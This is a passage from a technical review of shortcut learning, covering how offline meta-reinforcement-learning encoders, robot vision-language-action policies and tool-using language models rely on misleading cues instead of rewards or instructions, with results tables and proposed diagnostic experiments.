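In Point-Robot-Sparse, MetaSTAR kept half of its return and the others kept between 15% and 31%. The remaining loss does not necessarily come from the shortcut, because a robot that has not yet found the goal has little evidence of the goal's location. In Cheetah-Vel-Sparse, MetaSTAR and UNICORN lost similar shares of their return, and MetaSTAR already had its advantage with recorded contexts.

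Removing the world-model losses generally lowered returns with both kinds of context, so prediction helps. MetaSTAR also trains its policy on imagined experience, and removing the caution it applies to that experience hurt performance in many families. Its lead over the other methods could therefore have several causes besides a cleaner z.

On goals outside the training range, MetaSTAR scored 59 in Ant-Dir, where no other method scored above 1. In Point-Robot-Sparse it scored 7, slightly below CORRO's 10. Each result comes from three training runs.

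### Inferring the task without an encoder

A network that predicts outcomes from the state, the action and z can also replace the encoder at test time. We can try different values of z and keep the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable:

ẑ = argmax Σ log p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, z)

The sum runs over the transitions in the context. States and actions appear only as conditions, so the probability of choosing an action does not affect it. In the earlier example of ten unrewarded steps to the right, only the rewards would count, and they make "left" more likely.

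Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, base their method, BATI, on this kind of maximum-likelihood inference. They attribute the failure of earlier methods to encoders that approximate Bayesian inference under the training distribution, which includes the behaviour policies. In their simulated robot experiments, BATI correctly inferred the task from contexts unlike those in training and outperformed other methods, even with considerable noise in the environment.

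BATI is the only method in this section that removes the behaviour cue from inference by design. CSRO and ER-TRL reduce the cue, but how much depends on the recordings. UNICORN, temporal consistency and MetaSTAR only make rewards more useful to the encoder.

*Behaviour foundation models* are policies that can pursue many different reward functions depending on z. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), the agent uses the states and rewards it has observed to choose each new z, and the rewards are its only source of information about the task. Its earlier choices of z affect which rewards it sees, but they are not evidence about the task.

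Inferring the task by likelihood moves the difficulty from the encoder to the predictive model. In the earlier relabelling example, a model predicted a reward of 1.5 for a cheetah running above its target speed, where the true reward was −1.5. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, this error lowers the log-likelihood of the correct task by 18 nats. A confident but wrong prediction can therefore rule out the correct task after a single step, even though behaviour played no part in the inference.

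Ambiguous recordings cause a different failure. The model can then predict every recorded outcome without using z, as BOReL's decoder can, so every value of z may give the observed context the same likelihood.

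## Gathering better experience at test time

An encoder that relies on behaviour still infers the right task when the behaviour in its context suits that task. Some remedies therefore change how the policy gathers its context without changing the encoder. Online training also changes the experience gathered, but it then trains the encoder on it.

### Why online mistakes can correct themselves

Li, Vuong and colleagues argue that the shortcut corrects itself when a policy trains online. A policy that mistakes one task for another behaves wrongly, and the resulting transitions join the training data for the task it was actually in. The data for different tasks then overlap more, so behaviour becomes weaker evidence of the task.

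In the invented example of the robot on a line, very few mistakes in the training data are enough for the evidence from reward to outweigh the evidence from behaviour. With expert recordings alone, ten steps to the right provide 29.4 nats of evidence for "right". Suppose that 1% of the training episodes instead come from a policy that guesses its task at random and then acts like an expert for the guess, so that half of these episodes go the wrong way. If each context is a single episode, a run to the right is now at most 199 times as likely under "right" as under "left", however long it lasts. Behaviour then provides at most 5.3 nats for "right", less than the 13.9 nats that ten unrewarded steps provide for "left".

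This calculation assumes that the encoder fits the training posterior exactly, but a real network may learn little from such rare counterexamples. The argument also requires that the new episodes have true rewards and correct task labels, and that the encoder trains on them as contexts. Li, Vuong and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. PEARL did worse online when its contexts came from all its stored data, which shows that the source of contexts matters, but doesn't show that mistakes repair the encoder. To test the argument directly, researchers could save the encoder at intervals during online training and give each saved version the same set of contexts with the rewards swapped. If the argument is right, the inferred task should follow the swapped rewards more often as overlap grows.

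### Online data without rewards

Pong, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, let the policy gather new experience but do without true rewards, which are often the expensive part. Their method, SMAC, first trains a PEARL-style encoder on recordings, together with a decoder that predicts rewards from the state, action and z. It then repeats four steps:

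1. The policy acts for an episode with a randomly drawn z and receives no rewards.
2. The encoder computes another z from a recorded context of some training task.
3. The decoder uses this second z to assign a reward to each step of the new episode, which joins that task's data.
4. The policy and critic train on the enlarged data.

Pong and colleagues plotted the paths of an ant before and after this phase. Before the phase, the ant ran in many directions when its context came from a recording, but only up and to the left when it had collected the context itself. Afterwards it ran in many directions with either kind of context, although its exploration still went mostly up and to the left.

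The earlier paths look like the shortcut, since the ant explored in one direction and then ran that way whatever its target. Pong and colleagues instead attribute them to the encoder producing values of z that were unfamiliar to the policy. Their result supports this explanation if the encoder stayed fixed during the second phase, as their main text and pseudocode specify. An encoder that ignored rewards would produce the same z from the same exploration in every task, so further training of the policy alone could not make the ant run in different directions. According to an appendix, however, the encoder trained in both phases, in which case the relabelled episodes may have repaired the encoder too.

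SMAC improved during the second phase in all six task families and often came close to a version trained online with true rewards. But its recordings were a mild test of the shortcut. Those of the running robots came from a single PEARL run that served every task, and those of a simulated robot arm came from a script that chose its action at random, so the arm might open a drawer when the task rewarded pushing a button.

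The robot-arm results also suggest that SMAC can help for other reasons. In a version with eight possible behaviours, the second phase raised returns only when it took place in the test environments, where the policy could see new arrangements of objects. Pong and colleagues report a decoder loss of about 0.25 on test tasks, where rewards are −1 or 0. If this is the mean squared error, a decoder that always predicted −0.5 would do equally well, so the assigned rewards would have carried little information about those tasks.

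### Starting without a guess

An exploration policy that starts from a random z acts like an expert for a guessed task, and its behaviour can then lead the encoder to infer that same task. In addition to penalising information about behaviour, CSRO avoids this initial guess by changing how the agent collects context. The agent takes random actions for a set number of steps. After that, it encodes all the context collected so far into a new z before each action, and adds each new transition to the context. At the end of the episode, it encodes the whole context into a final z, which the policy uses during evaluation.

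Gao and colleagues tested this procedure with five methods in three task families. It raised the average return in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was BOReL in HalfCheetah-Vel, where the average return fell from −56 to −90. The encoders of FOCAL and CSRO differ mainly in the penalty, so comparing their results shows how the procedure interacts with that penalty.

| Encoder | First actions | Point-Robot | HalfCheetah-Vel | Walker-Rand-Params |
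|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | From a random z | −14.9 | −69.5 | 247.5 |
| FOCAL | Random | −11.8 | −60.9 | 253.3 |
| CSRO | From a random z | −9.2 | −68.5 | 319.7 |
| CSRO | Random | −6.4 | −48.4 | 344.2 |

In Point-Robot, random actions add about 3 points with either encoder. In HalfCheetah-Vel, they add 9 points with FOCAL's encoder and 20 with CSRO's. The penalty in HalfCheetah-Vel adds only 1 point after a random guess but more than 12 after random actions, so each remedy may make the other more effective. But CSRO's returns after a random guess varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.

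Starting with random actions doesn't guarantee that the policy infers the task correctly. In Li, Vuong and colleagues' experiments, the policy began with random actions and still often ran the wrong way. CORRO did well in tests with random contexts, probably because its recordings included random movement. Gao and colleagues' recordings for HalfCheetah-Vel began only after 100,000 training steps, yet random actions helped there too.

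The procedure fails when random movement seldom reaches a reward. In a sparse-reward version of Point-Robot, CSRO scored 0.8, no better than FOCAL. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the random start with MetaCURE's separate exploration policy. They had to train it on the recorded data, and CSRO's return fell from −6.4 to −13.2 in Point-Robot and from −48.4 to −87.9 in HalfCheetah-Vel. They explain that such a policy stays close to the recorded data and becomes ineffective in states it hasn't seen.

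### Keeping only familiar episodes

The opposite strategy is to give the encoder contexts like those it trained on. Wang and colleagues show that estimates of a policy's return can be unreliable when adaptation episodes differ from the recordings, and they recommend adapting only with episodes that resemble the recordings. In their one-state example, every recorded expert action earns a reward of 1. In a new task, an agent that tries a wrong action gets 0, which never occurs in the recordings. If it discards failed attempts and keeps trying until an action earns 1, the remaining context resembles a training context and identifies the right task.

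Their method, IDAQ, uses an episode's return to judge whether it is familiar, because the recorded agents earned high returns in their own tasks. As Gao and colleagues describe the procedure in their comparison, it works as follows:

1. Store the representations of the training tasks.
2. Choose the stored z that is furthest from those already tried, and run an episode with it.
3. Keep the episode if its return exceeds that of every earlier one, and discard it otherwise.
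4. After ten such trials, infer z from the episodes kept, then continue to explore and update z.

On the line, a ten-step episode earns 7.7 on average if the guess is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong. If the task is "left", the filter will usually keep the episode in which the robot went left. Even an encoder that ignores rewards then infers "left". The encoder still relies on the shortcut, and its inference is correct because the filter used the rewards to select the episode.

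IDAQ trains its encoder in the same way as FOCAL, so differences in their scores mostly reflect how they collect contexts. In Point-Robot, IDAQ scored −5.2, while FOCAL scored −4.4 with recorded contexts and −14.9 after a random guess. In Walker-Rand-Params, IDAQ scored 297, compared with 253 for FOCAL after random actions. In HalfCheetah-Vel, both scored −60.9. IDAQ needs more exploration than CSRO's procedure, so part of its advantage may come from more attempts.

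With sparse rewards, IDAQ scored 6.5 and CSRO scored 0.8. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the layout of the goals. The robot earned a reward only within 0.2 of its goal, and on average four of the 30 training goals lay that close to each test goal. One of the stored guesses could therefore lead the robot to a reward even if the encoder inferred nothing. They tested this explanation by changing the layout in three ways.

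| Layout | Return |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5 |
| Reward radius reduced from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.4 |
| The four training goals near each test goal removed | 1.1 |
| Test goals in a quarter of the semicircle without training goals | 1.3 |

A filter can only select from the episodes it is given, and here no stored guess led to a reward. It also discards useful failures, such as the unrewarded visits that help BOReL's agent narrow down where the goal is.

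### Trial runs with a safety limit

Discarded episodes still happen in the real environment, which matters if a wrong guess about the task is dangerous. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with the same rewards and dynamics but different safety rules. Each step has a cost of 1 if unsafe and 0 otherwise. The encoder receives costs instead of rewards, but it can still take the shortcut of inferring the task from behaviour, because agents trained under different rules move differently.

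Their method, COSTA, stores up to ten representations for each training task and runs the policy with them. It stops an episode once the total cost exceeds the limit by a set margin. It then scores each episode, including those it cut short:

- the return, if the cost is within the allowed limit
- minus the cost, if the cost is too high
- a fixed value below all the others, if the return is below a minimum

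COSTA computes its final z from the episodes with the highest scores. One ablation replaces the stored representations with Thompson sampling, another averages over all episodes without scoring them, and a third omits the relabelled costs used to train the encoder. The table gives costs relative to the safety limit, so values above 1 are unsafe.

| Version | AntDir: return | Cost | CheetahWalk: return | Cost |
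|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1071 | 0.40 | 248 | 0.00 |
| Thompson sampling | 1043 | 1.43 | 220 | 5.60 |
| No scoring | 547 | 4.50 | 138 | 2.52 |
| No relabelled costs | 1055 | 0.38 | 205 | 5.21 |

Selecting episodes matters in both families because, without scoring, the final z mixes evidence from every guess, including the wrong ones. In AntDir, relabelling adds almost nothing once the agent selects its episodes well. In CheetahWalk, the version without relabelling was already unsafe with recorded contexts, so better collection alone could not have fixed it.

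Guan and colleagues also tested a version of IDAQ that samples its guesses instead of storing them. It exceeded the safety limit in five of six families. In AntDir, it earned less reward than FOCAL (757 against 1010) and had a higher safety cost (4.51 against 4.00). They say this is because nothing guarantees that one of the sampled episodes will resemble the training data.

SELECT, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Policy Constraints and Proximal Context Collection*, stays close to the learned policy without filtering. At each step, the agent infers z, lets the policy choose an action and adds random noise:

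a = π(s, z) + clip(ε, ε_min, ε_max)

Here ε is Gaussian noise, clipped to limit its size. The agent adds the result to its context and repeats the process. The noise makes the context more varied, but small noise won't turn round a cheetah that has guessed "forward" and is running at full speed.

SELECT outperformed CSRO and four other methods in six task families, with five runs each. It uses CSRO's encoder loss but trains the policy differently, imitating only the recorded actions that it estimates to be better than average. Li, Liang and colleagues report no ablation that separates the effect of this change from that of the noise, so we can't tell how much the collection procedure contributed.

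### Choosing among representations during an episode

*Meta-Normalizing Flow for Data-Limited Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests agents that receive no context in advance and must adapt within the episode. Its method, Meta-NF, uses UNICORN's encoder and decoder. At each step, the encoder maps each transition so far to its own z. The decoder then uses each z to predict the rewards and next states of the episode so far, and the policy acts on the z with the smallest prediction error.

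Meta-NF also replaces the usual Gaussian policy with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent more complicated distributions of actions. Liu and Zhang expect this to keep the agent's behaviour, and hence its contexts, closer to the recordings. They trained mostly on ten tasks per family, with 50 expert episodes for each. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Version | Cheetah-Dir, training tasks | Ant-Dir, new tasks | Cheetah-Vel, new tasks |
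|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −90 | 32 | −310 |
| Selection only | 1287 | 222 | −347 |
| Flow policy only | 128 | 116 | −162 |
| Both | 1083 | 433 | −149 |

Selection accounts for nearly all the gain in Cheetah-Dir, where the version with neither change earned about as much as a policy that ignores rewards. It helps much less in Cheetah-Vel, where it lowers the return when used without the flow policy.

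The decoder compares all candidates on the same states and actions, so the choice between them depends on outcomes. But the encoder has to produce a correct candidate first. A cheetah may sway both ways before it starts running, so even an encoder that reads only velocity could produce one z for "forward" and another for "backward". The decoder could then use the rewards to choose between them. In Cheetah-Vel, however, such an encoder would not produce a candidate for every target speed from a slow cheetah's early transitions.

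### Wrong guesses and unfamiliar contexts

Context that resembles the training data can preserve the shortcut, because a policy acting on a wrong guess about the task can produce an expert-like run that seems to confirm the guess. Random movement avoids this, but it may produce a z that the policy has never learnt to use. Both failures lower the return, so average returns alone can't distinguish them.

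An experimenter can test for self-confirming guesses by setting the first guess. In HalfCheetah-Dir, they would run each task twice, with an initial z for "forward" and then for "backward". If the cheetah's final direction follows the initial z instead of the target, the guess is self-confirming. For methods that start with random actions, a short scripted run in either direction could replace the initial z.

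The experimenter can detect an unfamiliar z by measuring its distance from the z values of the training contexts, and then replace it with the nearest one. If the robot now runs well towards its target, the encoder had roughly identified the task but the policy could not use the original z. If the robot runs well in the wrong direction, the encoder probably inferred the wrong task.

Methods that filter episodes should also be compared with an agent that keeps whichever stored z earned the highest return in its trial runs. This agent needs no context encoder at test time. If it does as well as the full method with the same number of episodes, the benefit comes from trial and error, not from better use of the context.

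## Prompted transformers, robots and tool-using agents

When Prompt-DT runs the wrong way in HalfCheetah-Dir, it is mostly because of how it learns to represent its context, since the same kind of transformer did far better when Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the raw prompt with a learned representation, z. They trained the encoder that produces z with three different losses.

| First part of the input | HalfCheetah-Dir: matched | Mismatched | Implied share of wrong-way runs | Hopper-Param: matched | Mismatched |
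|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steps (Prompt-DT) | 1177 | −25 | 51% | 234 | 203 |
| z from FOCAL's loss (FOCAL-DT) | 1209 | 652 | 23% | 293 | 284 |
| z from UNICORN-SUP's loss (UNICORN-SUP-DT) | 1227 | 1065 | 7% | 308 | 297 |
| z from UNICORN-SS's loss (UNICORN-SS-DT) | 1233 | 1186 | 2% | 304 | 291 |

In HalfCheetah-Dir, the four versions differ by less than 5% when contexts are matched but by more than 1,200 points when they are mismatched. The three losses rank in the same order as they did without a transformer. In Hopper-Param, where the tasks differ in physics and every robot hops forward, mismatched contexts don't lower any version's performance by much.

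FOCAL-DT's improvement over Prompt-DT is surprising, because FOCAL's loss does not favour rewards over behaviour. Prompt-DT learns only by imitating recorded actions, and its prompt comes from the same task's recording as those actions, so it can imitate them by copying the prompt's running direction, without using rewards. FOCAL's loss does slightly encourage the encoder to use rewards when some recorded behaviour doesn't suit the task. The inputs also differ. FOCAL's encoder receives the reward for each step, while Prompt-DT receives the total reward still to come, which depends on everything the agent does later. Giving Prompt-DT the reward for each step instead would show how much of the improvement comes from this difference.

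### Rewards in the context

A transformer can learn to rely on rewards when the behaviour in its training contexts doesn't reveal the goal. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer in the same way as DPT, on contexts from a policy that explored a five-by-five grid with no information about the reward's location. In new grids, the transformer earned close to the maximum return once its context contained a single reward, even from starting points at least six steps away.

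Removing the rewards from the context hardly changed how well the transformer's internal activity reflected the layout of the grid. The layout is the same wherever the goal is, so the transformer can learn it from states and actions alone. It may still have used rewards to locate the goal, since only rewards reveal where the goal is. Fang and Rajan could also read the direction of the goal from the internal activity.

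Ordinary language models have no such training, but developers often put a model's earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt to help it improve. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores matter. They had a 9-billion-parameter model repeatedly attempt programming problems and tasks in a text-based science game. For the programming problems, the reward was the share of tests its program passed. Seeing earlier attempts improved the model's results whether the rewards shown with them were true, random, flipped (so the best attempts appeared worst) or missing. Its results on the programming problems were slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

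Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five earlier attempts in every condition. Among 360 pairs of a model and a programming problem, models did better with the attempts and their true rewards than with no attempts in 147. In only 14 of these did true rewards also beat both random and flipped rewards. However, that count is a poor measure of small effects. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs, or about 49. Since they came first in only 14, ties must have been common.

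A more sensitive test measured how much including an attempt in the prompt raised the model's probability of writing the same program again. The table gives the rise in log-probability per token and the share of new programs that matched the attempt.

| Rewards in the prompt | Worst attempt: rise | Repeated | Best attempt: rise | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
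| True | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| Flipped for this attempt | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction expected of a learner that uses rewards, but the changes are small. Comparing a prompt with rewards to one without, Kwon and colleagues estimate that reward has about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Labelling the worst attempt as good rather than bad makes a difference of 0.114, or 27%. The worst attempt recurred in 2.5% of new programs even when shown with its true low reward, compared with 0.7% when the model saw no attempts. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a far larger effect, raising its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

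Other experiments found that rewards matter more. In *PARL* (2025), a language model playing Blackjack scored an average of 0.2 per game with a full history of its games, −0.12 when the rewards in that history were random, and −0.09 with no history. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also reports worse performance when every reward in the prompt is zero. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that erasing a model's internal representation of the scores in its later layers weakened the link between an answer's reward and the change in that answer's probability, while erasing it in the early layers had little effect.

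These results are compatible if the models process rewards but weight them differently depending on the problem. A language model has already learned a good deal about what correct programs look like, so an earlier attempt can help it even without a score. This prior knowledge helps less when only the outcomes show which choices are rewarded. *Reward Is Enough* includes a case of this kind, in which a model's predictions of the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended kept improving. Nobody has varied the model's prior knowledge while holding the rest of the experiment fixed. Kwon and colleagues left out models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, so their results don't apply to DPT.

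### Robots that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction specifies the task, so the policy doesn't need to infer it from rewards. But people usually record robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the scene also identifies the task.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as a limit. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and a visual scene v,

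I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. It corresponds to the h(e) bits that rewards added to behaviour in the earlier two-direction example. If every scene has only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and a policy can fit the recordings perfectly without using the instruction.

Lian and colleagues trained policies that never received an instruction, to find out how close real benchmarks come to this. LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups, and the Goal group is the only one in which several tasks share a scene.

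| LIBERO group | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal group has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what guessing would achieve. The 97.4% in the same row shows that this kind of policy can learn to follow instructions when the recordings make them necessary.

The other rows show that a policy could succeed without instructions, but not whether a policy trained with instructions relies on them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by running three trained policies without instructions. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

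Fang and colleagues also gave the policies new instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's old training task in 78.6%, while π0.5 completed them in 13.2% and 60.9%. Competent performance of the old task is a clear sign of the shortcut, whereas low success alone could mean that the new tasks were too hard because the robot had never practised them. When they removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

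Their remedy needs no retraining of the policy. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 6 cm to the left with it. Setting ω = 3 triples this 4 cm difference, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. The method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only policy supplied the no-instruction action. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The method can only amplify a model's existing response to the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT appears to have responded very little.

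Lian and colleagues instead change the training. They add an objective that favours

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

so that the action has to reveal something about the instruction that the scene does not. Success in a simulated test with unfamiliar scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. In principle, though, this objective has the same weakness as the penalties on behaviour in z. If the scene determines the instruction exactly, p(ℓ | v) is already 1, and no action can increase the difference.

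### Changing what the robot sees in training

Large robot datasets combine smaller ones from different laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes, and found little variety within each part and little overlap between parts. They told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from another part.

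Xing and colleagues measure the correlation between what matters for the task (u) and what doesn't (v) by their normalised mutual information. For two equally large parts that share no values of u or v, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each part. If each part has one object and one camera position, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally likely objects and four equally likely camera positions in each, C is 8 bits and the correlation falls to 1/3. They conclude that variety weakens the shortcut. But the unnormalised information stays at exactly one bit in both cases, because the camera position still reveals which part an episode comes from. Only overlap between the parts can remove that bit.

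In the simulated experiments, widening the range of viewpoints or bringing the two ranges closer together took all three policies from complete failure on new pairings of camera and object to some success. But variety hurt when it created new correlations. Going from two viewpoints to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, reduced one policy's success on new pairings to zero.

An experiment on a real robot arm suggests that a little extra data may be enough to prevent the shortcut. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from camera A and another from camera B, then tested it with the cameras swapped. People scored from 0 to 1 how far the robot performed the task it had been trained on from that camera instead of the instructed one.

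| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object never appears in the swapped pairings, so the camera is still enough to tell the two original tasks apart. But each camera now goes with two instructions, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose the right task. Once it uses instructions for this, it evidently also follows them in the swapped pairings.

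Artificial images are cheaper than new recordings, and Tong and colleagues studied how many to add to real training data. They generated versions of 200 real episodes with new backgrounds and lighting, trained π0 on different mixtures, and scored how accurately it predicted recorded actions in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The score was 56 with equal amounts of real and artificial data, 60 with twice as much artificial data, 37 with three times as much, and 54 with four times as much. More artificial data is therefore not always better, but results this uneven are a weak basis for a general rule. Their method for choosing the mixture in advance, based on the statistics of image features, picked equal amounts.

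On a real robot, this mixture raised π0's success at picking up a toy against a new background from 5% to 85%, over 20 trials. Success in the familiar setting also rose, from 40% to 70%, so part of the gain is not specific to new backgrounds. The test also doesn't pair an instruction with a background that suggests a different task, so a policy could fail because the images are unfamiliar, without mistaking one task for another.

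### Setting the instruction against the cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) train a policy on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and then test it with the cues swapped. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training.

In the main experiment, two LIBERO tasks differ in which bowl the robot must pick up, and the cue is the camera angle. An attempt counts as a shortcut if the gripper is closer to the wrong bowl when it first closes. The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after a remedy called task scrubbing.

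| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed | Success, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before the remedy, SmolVLA and π0 both did badly on crossed pairs, but for different reasons that success rates alone would not have shown. π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time. SmolVLA never did, but it still succeeded in only 10% of episodes.

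All these policies learnt from the same recordings, so the data do not fully determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. SmolVLA-V1 differs from SmolVLA in using an older version of the same pretrained vision-language model. Being much larger than SmolVLA did not stop π0 and π0.5 from taking the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the networks in turn and found that images push the planned action towards the cue's task in the early layers of each policy they examined. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to correct this, but in π0 the correction is weak or absent.

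Task scrubbing trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features, and trains the visual part of the policy to make that classifier fail. This resembles CSRO's penalty, but it doesn't erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the features. Gerigk and colleagues attribute the method's effect to the features changing throughout training, which makes the instruction a more dependable guide. Penalising attention to images worked less well and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

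Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. When the cup's colour was the only cue that matched the task in training, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background was added as a second cue, it followed the cues in all crossed trials, and scrubbing reduced this to zero. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials. The evidence covers only pairs of tasks, and Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly by its results on crossed pairs, which a designer without crossed pairs to test on could not do. One of the three π0.5 runs on LIBERO still had a shortcut rate of about 90% after scrubbing.

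### Tools for the wrong question

The cue can also be a few words in a prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and usually called for a search, and half were mathematical. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a made-up web-index label or a request to put the answer between tags.

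They then gave the model mathematical questions with and without the cue. The web-index label raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on one set of school-level problems, and by 19.9 points on harder ones. Accuracy on the school-level problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would have shown little of the change. The training reward also depended only on correct answers, so it did not penalize unnecessary searches.

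Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the cue went with search questions in training, using the request for answer tags.

| Training examples with the cue that called for a search | Extra searches, harder problems | Extra searches, school-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

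The shortcut still formed at 80%, where one in five training questions with the cue was mathematical. But in CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, so no single proportion of counterexamples prevents shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also trained each version only once, so the drop between 80% and 70% may be less sharp than it looks.

When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to the mathematical questions, the model made hardly any extra use of Python on factual ones. They attribute this to competence, because the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while its mathematics barely improved. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When they attached the programming cues to factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model learned to answer those questions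 and the correlation was as strong as for the web-index label. Correlation and competence together were therefore not enough to produce a large effect. Meaning alone wasn't enough either, since the web-index label had almost no effect before training.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge every tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. The extra searches fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on mathematical questions held up. No mathematical question in training contained the cue, so the effect of the penalty must have generalised from other unnecessary calls. An agent that never searched would also make no extra searches on mathematical questions, so the search rate on factual questions is needed to show that the agent has learnt when a search is useful.

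### Instructions, needs and rewards

In all these cases, as in the running tasks, two cues indicate the same behaviour during training, and a policy can succeed by following either. The neglected cue differs from case to case, which affects which remedies can work. An instruction identifies the task by itself, so a designer can make the image less informative about the task without losing anything, provided the robot can still see the objects. In the running tasks, by contrast, the encoder needs the misleading cue, velocity, to interpret the reward.

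A tool-using agent has to infer from the question whether it needs a tool. Because this need isn't a separate input, an experimenter can't swap it like a reward or an instruction, and has to add or remove the misleading cue instead. Supervision is also harder than for the simulated robots, whose reward functions are known exactly, because someone has to judge whether each tool call was necessary.

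A robot's mistakes also don't change its instruction, so a wrong first movement doesn't produce false evidence about the task. When a context-conditioned policy collects its own context, its mistakes can produce such evidence. Language models that keep their earlier attempts in the prompt are closer to this kind of policy than to the instructed robot. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, 30.5% of new programs repeated one of the ten attempts in the prompt. Labelling all ten as failures reduced this share only to about 27%, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.
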